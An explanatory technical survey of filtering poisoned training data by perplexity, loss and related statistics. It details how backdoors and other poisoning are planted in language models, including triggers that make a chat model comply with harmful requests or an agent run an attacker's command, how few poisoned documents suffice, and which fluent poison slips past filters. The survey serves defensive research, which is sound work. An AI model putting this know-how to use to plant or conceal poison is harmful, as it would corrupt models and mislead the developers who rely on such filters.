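# Detecting poisoned training examples with entropy, embedding distance and perplexity

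## Poisoned training examples and how a detector is judged

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. These are called *poisoned examples*, and their share of the training set is the *poison rate*. One defence leaves the training procedure unchanged and filters the data. It computes a statistic for each example, commonly perplexity, entropy or embedding distance, and drops the examples with suspicious values. Whether such a filter protects a model depends on how unusual the poisoned examples are by the chosen statistic, and on how few of them are enough for the attack to succeed.

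### Routes into the training data

Large models usually learn in stages. Pretraining uses huge collections of web text or captioned images, and fine-tuning then adjusts the model on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour its developers want. Attackers can insert poisoned examples into the training data for either stage.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the standard reference for web data, studied ten popular image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses with labels or captions. Anyone who trains on such a list downloads the images afresh, and by then some of the domains have expired and can be bought. For at most $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M. To test whether such a small share could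 matter, the researchers trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified the picture they had chosen in 60% of cases.

They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. Maintainers of six datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, which no longer match if a file changes. However, checking hashes also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them for legitimate reasons. This is a good reason to check what an example contains as well as where it came from.

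Crowdsourced text has a different weakness. Language models train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a snapshot can capture a malicious edit before editors revert it, although they revert most vandalism quickly. Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia documents in this way, though they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that.

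Comment sections let attackers reach much more of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added simulated comments to stored copies of web pages, to avoid touching live sites, and ran them through a realistic data pipeline. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. About 72% of the inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the language and quality filters. Together, these rates give an inclusion rate of 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of a modern pretraining corpus. Pages with ordinary comments passed the same filters 7.2% of the time. The team did not consider this difference significant, so quality filters can't be relied on to detect poison.

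Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and developers usually gather them more carefully, but they often buy the data from outside contractors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) say that attackers might infiltrate those contractors, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less.

### What poison does to a model

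Most of the research concerns *backdoors*, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a pattern, word, style or topic. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) starts from the classic image version, in which each poisoned picture carries a small patch of pixels and is labelled with the attacker's target class. The trained model assigns pictures with the patch to the target class but classifies ordinary pictures correctly, so its test scores look normal. The *attack success rate* is the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker intended.

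A careful reader could catch the poison in that version by its wrong labels. *Clean-label poison* has correct labels or captions, so a reader can't catch it that way. The term describes how the examples look rather than what they do, so a clean-label attack can also be a backdoor.

Targeted poisoning aims at particular inputs or tasks and may need no added trigger. The single misclassified picture in the LAION experiment is one example. In language models, *PoisonForge* (2026) reports attacks that confine the planted behaviour to chosen tasks. The poisoned model's scores on standard capability benchmarks stay within one percentage point of the original's, so ordinary evaluation would miss these attacks.

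Other poison shifts a model's behaviour more generally. Graf and colleagues mixed in text that praised one company over a competitor, and the resulting models tended to favour that company. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) uses fine-tuning data made up of short, apt answers to everyday requests, such as a temperature conversion. The data contains no overt reference to the United Kingdom, yet models trained on it become markedly pro-British. Some poison is meant only to damage the model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's performance on clean text worsens as the poison rate grows, roughly following a power law.

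### Three statistics

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, based on the probability the model assigns to each successive token (a word or a piece of one). A routine sentence gets a low perplexity and a run of random characters a very high one. Souly and colleagues planted one of their backdoors with documents that contained several hundred random tokens, which perplexity should expose. Poison that reads as normal prose should be harder to detect this way. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used documents that resemble ordinary technical writing, and they argue that this gives anomaly filters little to detect.

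Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It is near zero when the model is almost certain and high when it gives many answers about equal probability. A trigger can dominate a backdoored classifier so strongly that its prediction stays confident even when the defender alters the rest of the image, and unusually low entropy is then a sign of poisoning. Qi and colleagues caution that the assumption that the trigger dominates fails for many attacks whose trigger is not confined to one spot. Entropy can also be computed over attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each part of a text.

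Embedding distance is measured between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent examples internally. Examples that the model treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. Poisoned examples with a common trigger may therefore form their own cluster or lie far from clean examples with the same label. According to Qi and colleagues, this separation is less visible when the poison rate is low, and an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the detector, can suppress it.

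### Score, threshold, removal

Whatever the statistic, the defender computes a score for each example, flags those on the suspicious side of a threshold, removes them and trains on the rest. Qi and colleagues formalise this as a function that maps an example to its characteristics, followed by a decision function that returns "poisoned" or "clean". The threshold is hard to set because the defender seldom knows the poison rate. If the filter succeeds, the cleaned dataset can be used to train any model, including one much larger than the model used for scoring.

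Detectors differ more in where the score comes from. Some use a *reference model*, a fixed model that has not been trained on the suspect data, so its scores are available before training starts. A perplexity filter that uses an existing language model works this way, as do the embedding checks Draganov and colleagues ran with a ready-made sentence encoder. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets that combine several kinds of media, also does not require the defender to train the model under attack.

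The alternative is to train a model on the suspect data, let the attack succeed, and then examine how that model treats each example. Qi and colleagues call this the post-hoc workflow and found that most earlier detectors of poisoned examples used it. A backdoored model may react to the trigger itself, whereas a reference model, which never learned the backdoor, can show only that an example is unusual. But the reaction can be faint when poison is rare, and the defender has to train a model before removing anything. This is a minor expense for a small image classifier, but for a large language model's pretraining corpus it could mean doing the most expensive step twice, unless a smaller model trained on the same data gives usable scores.

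Qi and colleagues propose interfering with training instead. They train a model on the suspect data together with clean images with random labels. The random labels prevent the model from learning the normal link between image and label but leave the link between trigger and target class intact. They then treat the examples the model still fits as suspected poison. The method needs a small set of trusted images, which ranged from 250 to 2,000 in their tests on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs.

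### Measuring a detector's errors

The *true positive rate*, also called recall, is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean examples that it flags. A looser threshold raises both, so detection papers often fix one and report the other, for instance the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

AUROC summarises the trade-off over all thresholds in one figure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score poisoned examples as less suspicious than clean ones.

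*Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Unlike these figures, it depends on how common poison is, so it can be very low for a detector that looks excellent by every other measure.

Take a corpus of 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags about 238 documents. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,750 clean ones, or about 100,000. Precision is 238 divided by roughly 100,238, near 0.24%, so a person checking the flagged documents would read more than 400 of them for each poisoned one. Yet these error rates would normally go with an AUROC of 0.97 or better. The same detector looks very different on a small fine-tuning set with more poison in it:

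| Training set | Poisoned examples | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 250 (0.0025%) | 238 | 100,000 | 0.24% |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 950 | 90 | 91% |

To reach even 50% precision on the large corpus, the detector could afford to flag only about one clean document in 42,000.

Measurements show the same effect. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter for fine-tuning data that scores each example by its gradient, the change that training on the example would make to the model's weights. The filter caught every poisoned example at every poison rate tested, from 1% to 90%. But its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82% at poison rates up to 5% and 99% at rates above 50%. Because it missed no poisoned examples, false alarms account for the whole difference. Even the lowest rate tested, 1%,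 is hundreds of times higher than the rate in the 10-million-document example.

The harm from low precision depends on what developers do with the flagged examples. Deleting them automatically would remove 1% of the clean documents from the large corpus. Many developers could accept that loss, although it would fall mainly on the kinds of text that score as unusual. Having people review 100,000 documents is much harder to justify. A flag also doesn't show that an attack took place, since a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags about 100,000 documents in a corpus of this size even when nobody has poisoned it.

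### How much poison a filter can afford to miss

The figure of 250 documents in that example comes from an experiment by Souly and colleagues. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. The documents were meant to plant a crude backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

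Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. In 161 fine-tuning runs for *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) likewise found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

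Some backdoors need far more than 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours and did not test whether the pretrained backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues set a harder test, in which the backdoor had to survive that later training and make a software agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. In single runs, 250 documents gave a success rate of 0% at every model size they tried, and 2,500 gave 1.4% at best on the main test. At a poison rate of 0.1%, roughly half a million documents, their largest model reached 92.7% with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. They counted a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. In their largest model, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data rose together, so these results do not settle which of the two matters.

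Other work finds that the poisoned share of the data matters. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models that continued pretraining on text containing false statements preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the data was poisoned, 27–33% when 50% was, and over 55% when 90% or more was. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), the success rate of targeted poisoning of reasoning models rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% at a 2% poison rate, though that comparison alone does not separate the effect of share from that of count. A plausible reason the findings differ is that clean data almost never contains a rare trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the backdoor, while every clean document on the same subject can counteract a false belief.

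When an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, a filter should be judged by how many it leaves in the data. A filter with 95% recall reduces 250 poisoned documents to about 13, far below the 100 that failed in the pretraining experiments. The same filter may not be enough against a larger supply. It would leave 2,000 of the 40,000 LAION images that an attacker could have bought for $60, twice the number with which Carlini and colleagues achieved a 60% success rate. Leaving fewer than 1,000 would require recall above 97.5%, and even that might not be enough if the missed images are more potent than the removed ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters against pretraining poison need near-perfect recall.

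An imperfect filter helps more when the poison's effect depends on its share of the dataset. If half of a dataset consists of false statements, removing 95% of them along with 1% of the clean text leaves a poison rate just under 5%, lower than the lowest rate in the *Layer of Truth* results. However, in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poison that had no effect when it made up the whole fine-tuning set but had a strong effect when diluted with clean examples, so a filter that removes only part of the poison could in principle leave a more dangerous mixture. The model still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data.

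## Perplexity and loss of a whole example

Perplexity is the easiest of these statistics to compute for text, because any existing language model can serve as the reference model. The usual filter removes the examples with the highest perplexity. In experiments, this filter has caught little or none of the poison that reads as ordinary prose, and in some of them the poisoned text had lower perplexity than the clean text.

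### Calculating perplexity

For a text of n tokens to which the model gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

The expression in the outer brackets is the average loss per token, so loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and both rank examples identically. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

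A text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2 has logarithms of −0.69, −1.39, −2.30 and −1.61, which add up to −5.99. The average loss is 1.50, and the perplexity is about 4.5. Inserting a token with a probability of 0.0001, whose logarithm is −9.21, raises the average loss to 3.04 and the perplexity to about 21 if the other four tokens keep their probabilities. In a real text the rise is often larger, because an out-of-place token also makes the words after it harder to predict.

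The same token raises perplexity much less in a longer text. In a text of 100 tokens with a perplexity of 4.5, it raises the score only to about 4.8, and in a text of 1,000 tokens the change is under 1%. A score for the whole example is suited to poison that is unnatural throughout. It can easily miss a single strange word in a page of normal prose, so some detectors compute perplexity word by word or over short windows.

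The defender also has to choose which part of the example to score. Fine-tuning examples usually consist of a prompt and a response. Scoring the response given the prompt sometimes reveals a wrong answer, which scoring the prompt alone can't do. Scores also depend on the reference model. Text that resembles a model's training data gets a lower perplexity, and models divide text into tokens differently, so a threshold chosen for one model doesn't carry over to another.

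### Why defenders expected poison to score high

The high-perplexity filter was originally used to clean web text. Teams that build pretraining corpora have long scored web pages with a small language model trained on edited text, such as Wikipedia, and discarded pages with very high perplexity. Those pages tend to contain garbled characters, lists of search keywords or fragments of menus. A developer who already runs such a filter gets any protection it offers against poison without extra work.

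The argument for using perplexity against attackers is that high perplexity indicates low-quality text, and an attack may be the cause of the low quality (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025, *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*). Some well-known poison does have high perplexity. Rare words make convenient triggers because they hardly ever appear by accident, and a language model assigns them low probability for the same reason. The pretraining backdoor of Souly and colleagues, with its hundreds of random tokens per document, is an extreme case. But the argument assumes that attacks need unnatural text, and many don't.

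### Poison that reads as gibberish

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of unnatural poison. It describes a way for the owner of a dataset to prove that someone else trained a language model on it. The researchers added poisoned sequences that taught the model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. Poison amounting to less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough, and it did not noticeably lower the models' benchmark scores. The researchers did not try to disguise the sequences, and the sample they print is a jumble of word fragments, repeated names and stray punctuation.

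They tried two filters on the poison. A ready-made quality classifier rated every poisoned sequence as low quality, though they don't report how much clean text it would reject. For the perplexity filter, they scored the poison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and report an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2. They conclude that either filter would remove the poison.

If 8.6 really is a perplexity, it contradicts that conclusion. The model would typically have given each token a probability of about 12%, which is normal for fluent prose. Chaudhari and colleagues, using a different model, measured an average perplexity of 14.1 for ordinary responses, so the jumble would be less surprising than a normal answer.

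The figure of 8.6 makes much more sense as an average loss, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 5,400. The minimum of 6.2 would correspond to about 490. For comparison, assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary would give a loss of 11.8. This reading is an inference, since the paper labels the figure as perplexity and never mentions a logarithm, but a literal perplexity of 8.6 is hard to believe. Bouaziz and colleagues give no perplexity for clean text, no threshold and no detection rate. Their classifier result is better evidence that routine quality filtering would remove this poison.

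Unnatural triggers may not survive until training, because developers often have a language model paraphrase existing examples to produce more data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, paraphrased poisoned exam questions with three models. Triggers made of rare tokens disappeared completely, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8% of the examples. Topics used as triggers survived in more than 99%, presumably because the topic is part of what a question means. In a dataset produced this way, most of the remaining poison will be fluent.

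### Poison that reads as normal text

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the filter on fluently written poisoned examples. They were studying distillation, in which a small student model learns from the answers of a larger teacher model. They put 25 poisoned examples into the teacher's 10,000 fine-tuning examples. In each, the response to a product-review task also promoted a fictional company. The teacher then promoted the company in 69.4% of its answers on that task, and the student did so in 76.9%.

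The poisoned responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean responses in the training set. A filter that removed the responses with the highest perplexity would mostly have removed clean data.

But the experiment probably exaggerates the gap. The team used the same language model, Google's Gemma2-27B, to write the poisoned responses and to compute the perplexities, and a model usually assigns low perplexity to its own writing. The clean responses came from a collection of more than 70 older datasets, with a wide range of tasks and styles. A few clean responses with extremely high perplexity could also account for much of the difference between the averages. The team reports no AUROC and no detection rate at a given threshold. The result is good evidence that a filter that removes high-perplexity examples would miss this poison, but it only weakly supports the broader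 claim that poisoned text is generally more predictable than clean text.

In the *Thought-Transfer* experiments, poisoned and clean examples overlapped in perplexity. The attack alters only the written reasoning in a training example and leaves the question and final answer correct. *Thought-Transfer* compared 100 poisoned reasoning traces about organic chemistry with 100 clean ones about physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. A threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. Discarding examples at random would remove equal shares of both, so perplexity was no better than chance at this threshold.

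In the main experiments, poisoning 10 of 1,000 training examples was enough to make a model recommend a fictional textbook in 79% of relevant answers. On that dataset, the same threshold would remove one or two of the 10 poisoned examples and about 180 clean ones.

Perplexity failed even on a cruder version of this attack, in which a passage on another subject follows the original reasoning. Both parts are fluent, and the change of subject affects only a few of what may be thousands of tokens. A language model asked to rate the consistency of the reasoning did somewhat better on this version, flagging 41% of the poison at a false positive rate of 14%. At the same setting, it flagged only 18% of the poison in which the added material was worked into the original reasoning.

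Wu and colleagues give the most detailed measurements. Their attack, BenchDoor, plants a backdoor using datasets that also improve a model's score on a benchmark, which gives developers a reason to train on them. They tested it on three tasks. For multiple-choice exam questions, the trigger was the formatting of the answer labels. For tweets labelled by sentiment, the trigger was any text about AI, which the model learned to call negative. For harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the trigger was either of two topics, and the model learned to refuse requests about them. The attack success rate was at least 82% in each of 30 combinations of task, model and scenario.

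They scored the inputs with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and compared the poisoned ones with an equal number of clean ones. They treated high perplexity as suspicious:

| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | True positive rate at a false positive rate of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| Tweet sentiment | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
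| Sensitive requests | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

An AUROC of 0.084 means that a poisoned request had higher perplexity than a clean one in only about 8% of pairs. On the tweets and the requests, the filter would have deleted clean examples and kept all the poisoned ones. Every poisoned example had the wrong answer, but the perplexity of the input doesn't depend on the answer.

### Loss under a model trained on the suspect data

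If the defender trains a model on the suspect data, the model's loss on an example also reflects how well it has learned that example. For a classifier, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the example's label. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. For a fine-tuned language model, it is usually the average loss over the tokens of the response, given the prompt. A wrong label or answer can therefore affect the loss.

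Researchers have proposed opposite rules for using an example's loss to detect poisoning. In a 2023 paper on poisoning instruction-tuned language models, Wan and colleagues treated examples with high loss as suspicious. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Li and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2021, flags examples with low loss after the first few passes through the data, then trains the model to unlearn them. Others have tried the low-loss rule on captioned images.

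Poisoned examples can have higher or lower loss than clean ones, depending on how fast the model learns the poison. A mislabelled example contradicts what the model learns from similar clean examples. If there are few mislabelled examples, or their trigger is faint, the model learns the general pattern first and the exceptions late, so the loss on the mislabelled examples stays high. If many poisoned examples share a conspicuous trigger, the model learns it early, because the trigger always appears with the target label and few natural features are that consistent. The loss on those examples then falls below the loss on clean ones.

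In image experiments, poisoned examples can have lower or higher loss than clean ones, depending on the attack. Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For an ordinary backdoor, with a white square in the corner as its trigger, the poisoned images always had lower loss. When the square worked only on pictures of one class, the two groups were hard to tell apart, and the poisoned images often had higher loss. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs to poison only 0.05% of the images, the poisoned images had higher loss throughout training.

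Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, also tracked Narcissus on CIFAR-10, but found that its poisoned images had higher loss than clean ones until the tenth pass through the data and lower loss after that. The two teams used different networks, so whether poisoned images have higher or lower loss may depend on the defender's training set-up as well as on the attack. It can also depend on the poison rate. In the same paper, one trigger, a faint layer of random noise over the whole image, was harder to learn than clean data at low poison rates and easier at high ones.

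This makes a fixed rule unreliable. When Alex and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning on a dataset of German traffic signs, it cut the success rate of a small patch trigger from 90% to 2%, but two attacks that blend a pattern into the whole image still succeeded at least 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate over seven attacks, each tested separately, was 81% with the defence and 79% without it. Alex and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and Anti-Backdoor Learning combines detection with unlearning, so its detection rule may not explain every failure. Still, a rule that has the right sign only some of the time should work on some triggers and fail completely on others, as happened here.

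Wu and colleagues measured how poorly a loss filter performs on text when its sign is wrong. They adapted the high-loss rule and scored each response with a model that had made two passes through the poisoned data. The AUROCs were 0.029 for the exam questions and 0.000 for both the tweets and the sensitive requests. On those last two tasks, practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so a high-loss filter would remove nearly all the clean examples first. The score still separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly, and the researchers acknowledge that removing low-loss examples instead may help.

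The models' accuracy suggests that the signal was so strong because the backdoor was an easier task than judging sentiment. After training on the poisoned tweets, the two models Wu and colleagues tested classified about 73% of ordinary test tweets correctly, but gave the attacker's answer to at least 99.7% of texts about AI. A model that gets a quarter of ordinary tweets wrong will have a substantial loss on many clean examples, while its loss on the poisoned ones is close to zero. The contrast was similar for the exam questions, where accuracy on the real task was about 60% and the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time.

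The poison was easy to learn quickly because it made up 2% to 10% of the training data (266 to 1,000 examples) and the behaviour was a simple rule. High loss could still be the right signal for rarer or less consistent poison, such as a handful of mislabelled examples with nothing obvious in common.

### Following the loss through training

If neither high nor low loss reliably indicates poisoning, the defender can record the loss at many points during training and look for curves with an unusual shape. Alex and colleagues built a detector, BaDLoss, on this idea. The defender mixes 250 images known to be clean into the training data, trains a model for 30% of the normal training time, and records the loss on every image after each pass. Each image's score is the average distance between its list of losses and the 50 most similar lists from the clean images. The defender removes the 40% of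 images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. An image can get a high score because the model learned it unusually quickly or slowly, or because its loss was first higher and then lower than normal.

The researchers tested BaDLoss on datasets poisoned by several attacks at once. With 8–10% of the examples poisoned in total, it reduced the average attack success rate to 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on the traffic signs, compared with averages of 63% and 75% for the other defences they tested. On ImageNet-1k, a much larger set of 1.2 million photographs of which only 0.28% were poisoned, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate from 89% to 16%.

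BaDLoss also removes a lot of clean data. On the traffic signs, it removed 95% of the poisoned images. These made up about a tenth of the dataset, and the method removes 40% of all images, so it must also have removed about a third of the clean ones. It rejected 25.5% of clean images in the largest classes of sign and 52.5% in the smallest, probably because the model learns rare classes more erratically. On ImageNet-1k, about 3,400 images were poisoned and the method removed about 480,000, so fewer than 1% of the removed images can have been poisoned. On CIFAR-10, with one attack at a time, accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%. A defender who expects less poison could remove fewer images, but would have to guess how many.

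Telltale (Gao et al., 2025) needs no trusted images and removes far less clean data. It uses the part of the loss curve after the model has largely finished learning. The average loss hardly changes then, but the loss on each example still fluctuates from one pass to the next. Telltale compresses each curve with a small neural network and applies a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the curve fluctuates at different speeds. A clustering algorithm then searches for groups of examples that are separate from the rest. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance, so the algorithm can also find that a dataset has only one.

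On CIFAR-10, Telltale detected between 97% and 99.9% of the poison from four standard attacks, with false positive rates of at most 0.23%. It detected 97% of the poison from the backdoor that works on only one class and 96% from Narcissus. The abstract gives 95.52% as the lowest detection rate and 0.61% as the highest false positive rate, but the paper's results include a detection rate of 94.65% on recordings of spoken digits and a false positive rate of 1.24% on CIFAR-10 without any poison.

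These results are much better than those of BaDLoss, and the extra processing seems to be the reason. When Gao and colleagues left out both the compression and the Fourier transform, detection fell to 68.5% and the false positive rate rose to 47%. This is broadly consistent with BaDLoss, which works on unprocessed curves and has to discard many clean images. Despite its low error rates, Telltale still raises many false alarms when poison is rare. At a poison rate of 0.05%, Narcissus poisons 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Telltale would find 24 of them but also flag about 300 clean images, a precision of around 7%.

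It is less clear whether loss curves would help with large language models. Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on two text datasets and detected 99.4% and 95.4% of the poisoned examples, with false positive rates below 0.4%. But they trained small classifiers for 50 and 100 passes over the data, and the triggers were fixed words. Developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes, and pretraining may use most documents just once, so there is no comparable curve to examine.

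A developer could save copies of the model during pretraining and run each copy over the whole corpus. Calculating the losses takes about a third as much computation as training on the same data, by the rule of thumb that Alex and colleagues use. Ten copies would then need more than three times as much computation as the training run. A much smaller model would need less, but it may learn the poison at a different speed.

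### Filtering low values or both tails

The obvious response to Wu and colleagues' results is to flag low values instead of high ones, which turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. Input perplexity would then score 0.586 on the exam questions, 0.902 on the tweets and 0.916 on the sensitive requests. The loss on responses would score 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000, which would be excellent.

The defender has to choose whether to remove high- or low-perplexity text before knowing what the poison looks like. A filter that removed only low-perplexity text would keep the gibberish of *Winter Soldier* and the random tokens of Souly and colleagues, which the original filter was good at finding. Wu and colleagues could tell which choice was right because they had planted the poison themselves.

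Removing both tails avoids the choice between them, but the filter must then remove more clean data to catch the same amount of poison. If a developer is willing to lose 5% of the clean data, a two-sided filter must split that 5% between very high and very low scores, so it catches less on the side where the poison is. BaDLoss is in effect a two-sided filter, since it removes images that the model learned unusually fast or unusually slowly, and its losses of clean data were high. Removing both tails also doesn't help against poison with typical scores. In the *Thought-Transfer* test, the perplexities of poisoned and clean reasoning overlapped so much that a cutoff at either end would not be useful.

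Low scores are also common in harmless data. Licence notices, cookie warnings and templated product descriptions appear almost word for word on thousands of pages, so a language model predicts them easily. Developers may be glad to remove some of this text, but it would fill the list of suspicious examples and make the poisoned ones hard to find.

In fine-tuning data, harmless examples with low loss can be more valuable. Many such datasets include correct refusals of dangerous requests, often in stock phrases. In the sensitive-requests task, the poisoned responses were refusals and the clean responses on similar subjects were helpful answers, so part of the difference in loss may come from comparing stock refusals with detailed answers. If a dataset also contained legitimate refusals, filtering out low-loss examples would probably remove many of them too, weakening a behaviour the developer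 wants.

The perplexity gaps may also reflect the source of the text more than the poisoning. In the sentiment task, the poisoned texts were all about AI and written by a language model, while the clean texts were real tweets, which tend to contain slang and odd spelling. The generated texts would probably have lower perplexity under GPT-2 even if their labels were correct. A filter that removed them would be detecting machine-written text, which many fine-tuning datasets now contain in large amounts for legitimate reasons. Topic may similarly explain the gap for the poisoned requests, which were all about self-harm prevention or substance use. A fairer test would compare poisoned texts with clean ones on the same topic and from the same source, but Wu and colleagues don't report one for these two tasks.

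The exam questions come closest to such a test, because the poisoned and clean questions came from the same collection and differed mainly in how the answer labels were formatted. Input perplexity is only slightly better than guessing on these questions, at 0.586, even with the direction reversed. The loss on the answer does much better, at 0.971. This is the best evidence for a low-loss filter on text, though it comes from a single training run in which 5% of the examples were poisoned.

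## Perplexity changes within an example

A short trigger hardly changes the perplexity of a long text. In a 500-token passage with a perplexity of 4.47, inserting a token with a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity only to 4.54. Perplexity varies far more than that among clean texts.

The inserted token still stands out from its neighbours. The model gave the neighbouring tokens a typical probability of 22%, about 2,000 times that of the inserted token. Local tests measure this contrast within the text. They work best on triggers whose individual words are out of place, and much less well on poison that fits its surroundings.

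### Deleting one word at a time

The best-known local test comes from Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*. They designed it to clean the inputs of a finished model that might contain a backdoor, rather than to filter training data. GPT-2 first computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence. ONION then deletes the first word, computes the perplexity of what remains, puts the word back, and does the same for every other word. The suspicion score of word i is

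fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. A large positive score means that the sentence reads much more naturally without the word. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set as low as they could without hurting accuracy on clean sentences.

A data filter needs one score per example rather than one per word. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) bases this score on how much deleting a token changes the perplexity, and treats the whole example as suspicious if the change is large.

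Deleting words doesn't fully solve the problem of averaging, because fᵢ is still a difference between two averages over the text. The trigger in the 500-token passage scores only 0.07, while an unusual but harmless word with a probability of 0.01 scores 0.71 when added to a 20-token sentence of the same perplexity. The trigger would still rank first within its passage, but a single threshold for texts of different lengths would flag the harmless word and miss the trigger. Comparing total losses would avoid this, since the trigger adds 9.2 and the harmless word 4.6 whatever the length of the text.

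The original tests used short texts, namely tweets and sentences from film reviews and news articles. Across five attacks and two kinds of classifier, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean inputs by about one point. In one film review, it removed both the trigger, a two-letter nonsense word, and the harmless word "screen".

Such mistakes matter little when they only remove a word, but they would matter more in a filter that discards whole examples. When Qi, Chen and colleagues tested ONION against rare-word triggers in film reviews, it removed at least one word from 709 of 912 poisoned sentences and from 524 of 1,821 clean ones. A filter that discarded every sentence with a flagged word would therefore have discarded 78% of the poisoned sentences and 29% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 1% of a dataset were poisoned, fewer than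 3% of the discarded sentences would be poisoned.

The researchers also tried ONION on training data, again deleting words and keeping the examples. When the trigger was a rare word, the attack success rate on BERT, a language model widely used at the time, fell from 100% to 13%. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the rate fell only to 97%, because ONION left some of the sentence's words behind and the model learned those as the trigger. Discarding the whole example would avoid this failure if the detector flagged at least one of the words.

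### Whole sentences, syntax and style

A fluent trigger is unlikely to meet that condition. Deleting one word from a well-formed sentence usually makes it less natural, so the scores of its words can all be low or negative. *RAP* (2021) compared several defences at test time and found that ONION worked satisfactorily against rare words but failed against an inserted natural sentence, which hardly changes the perplexity.

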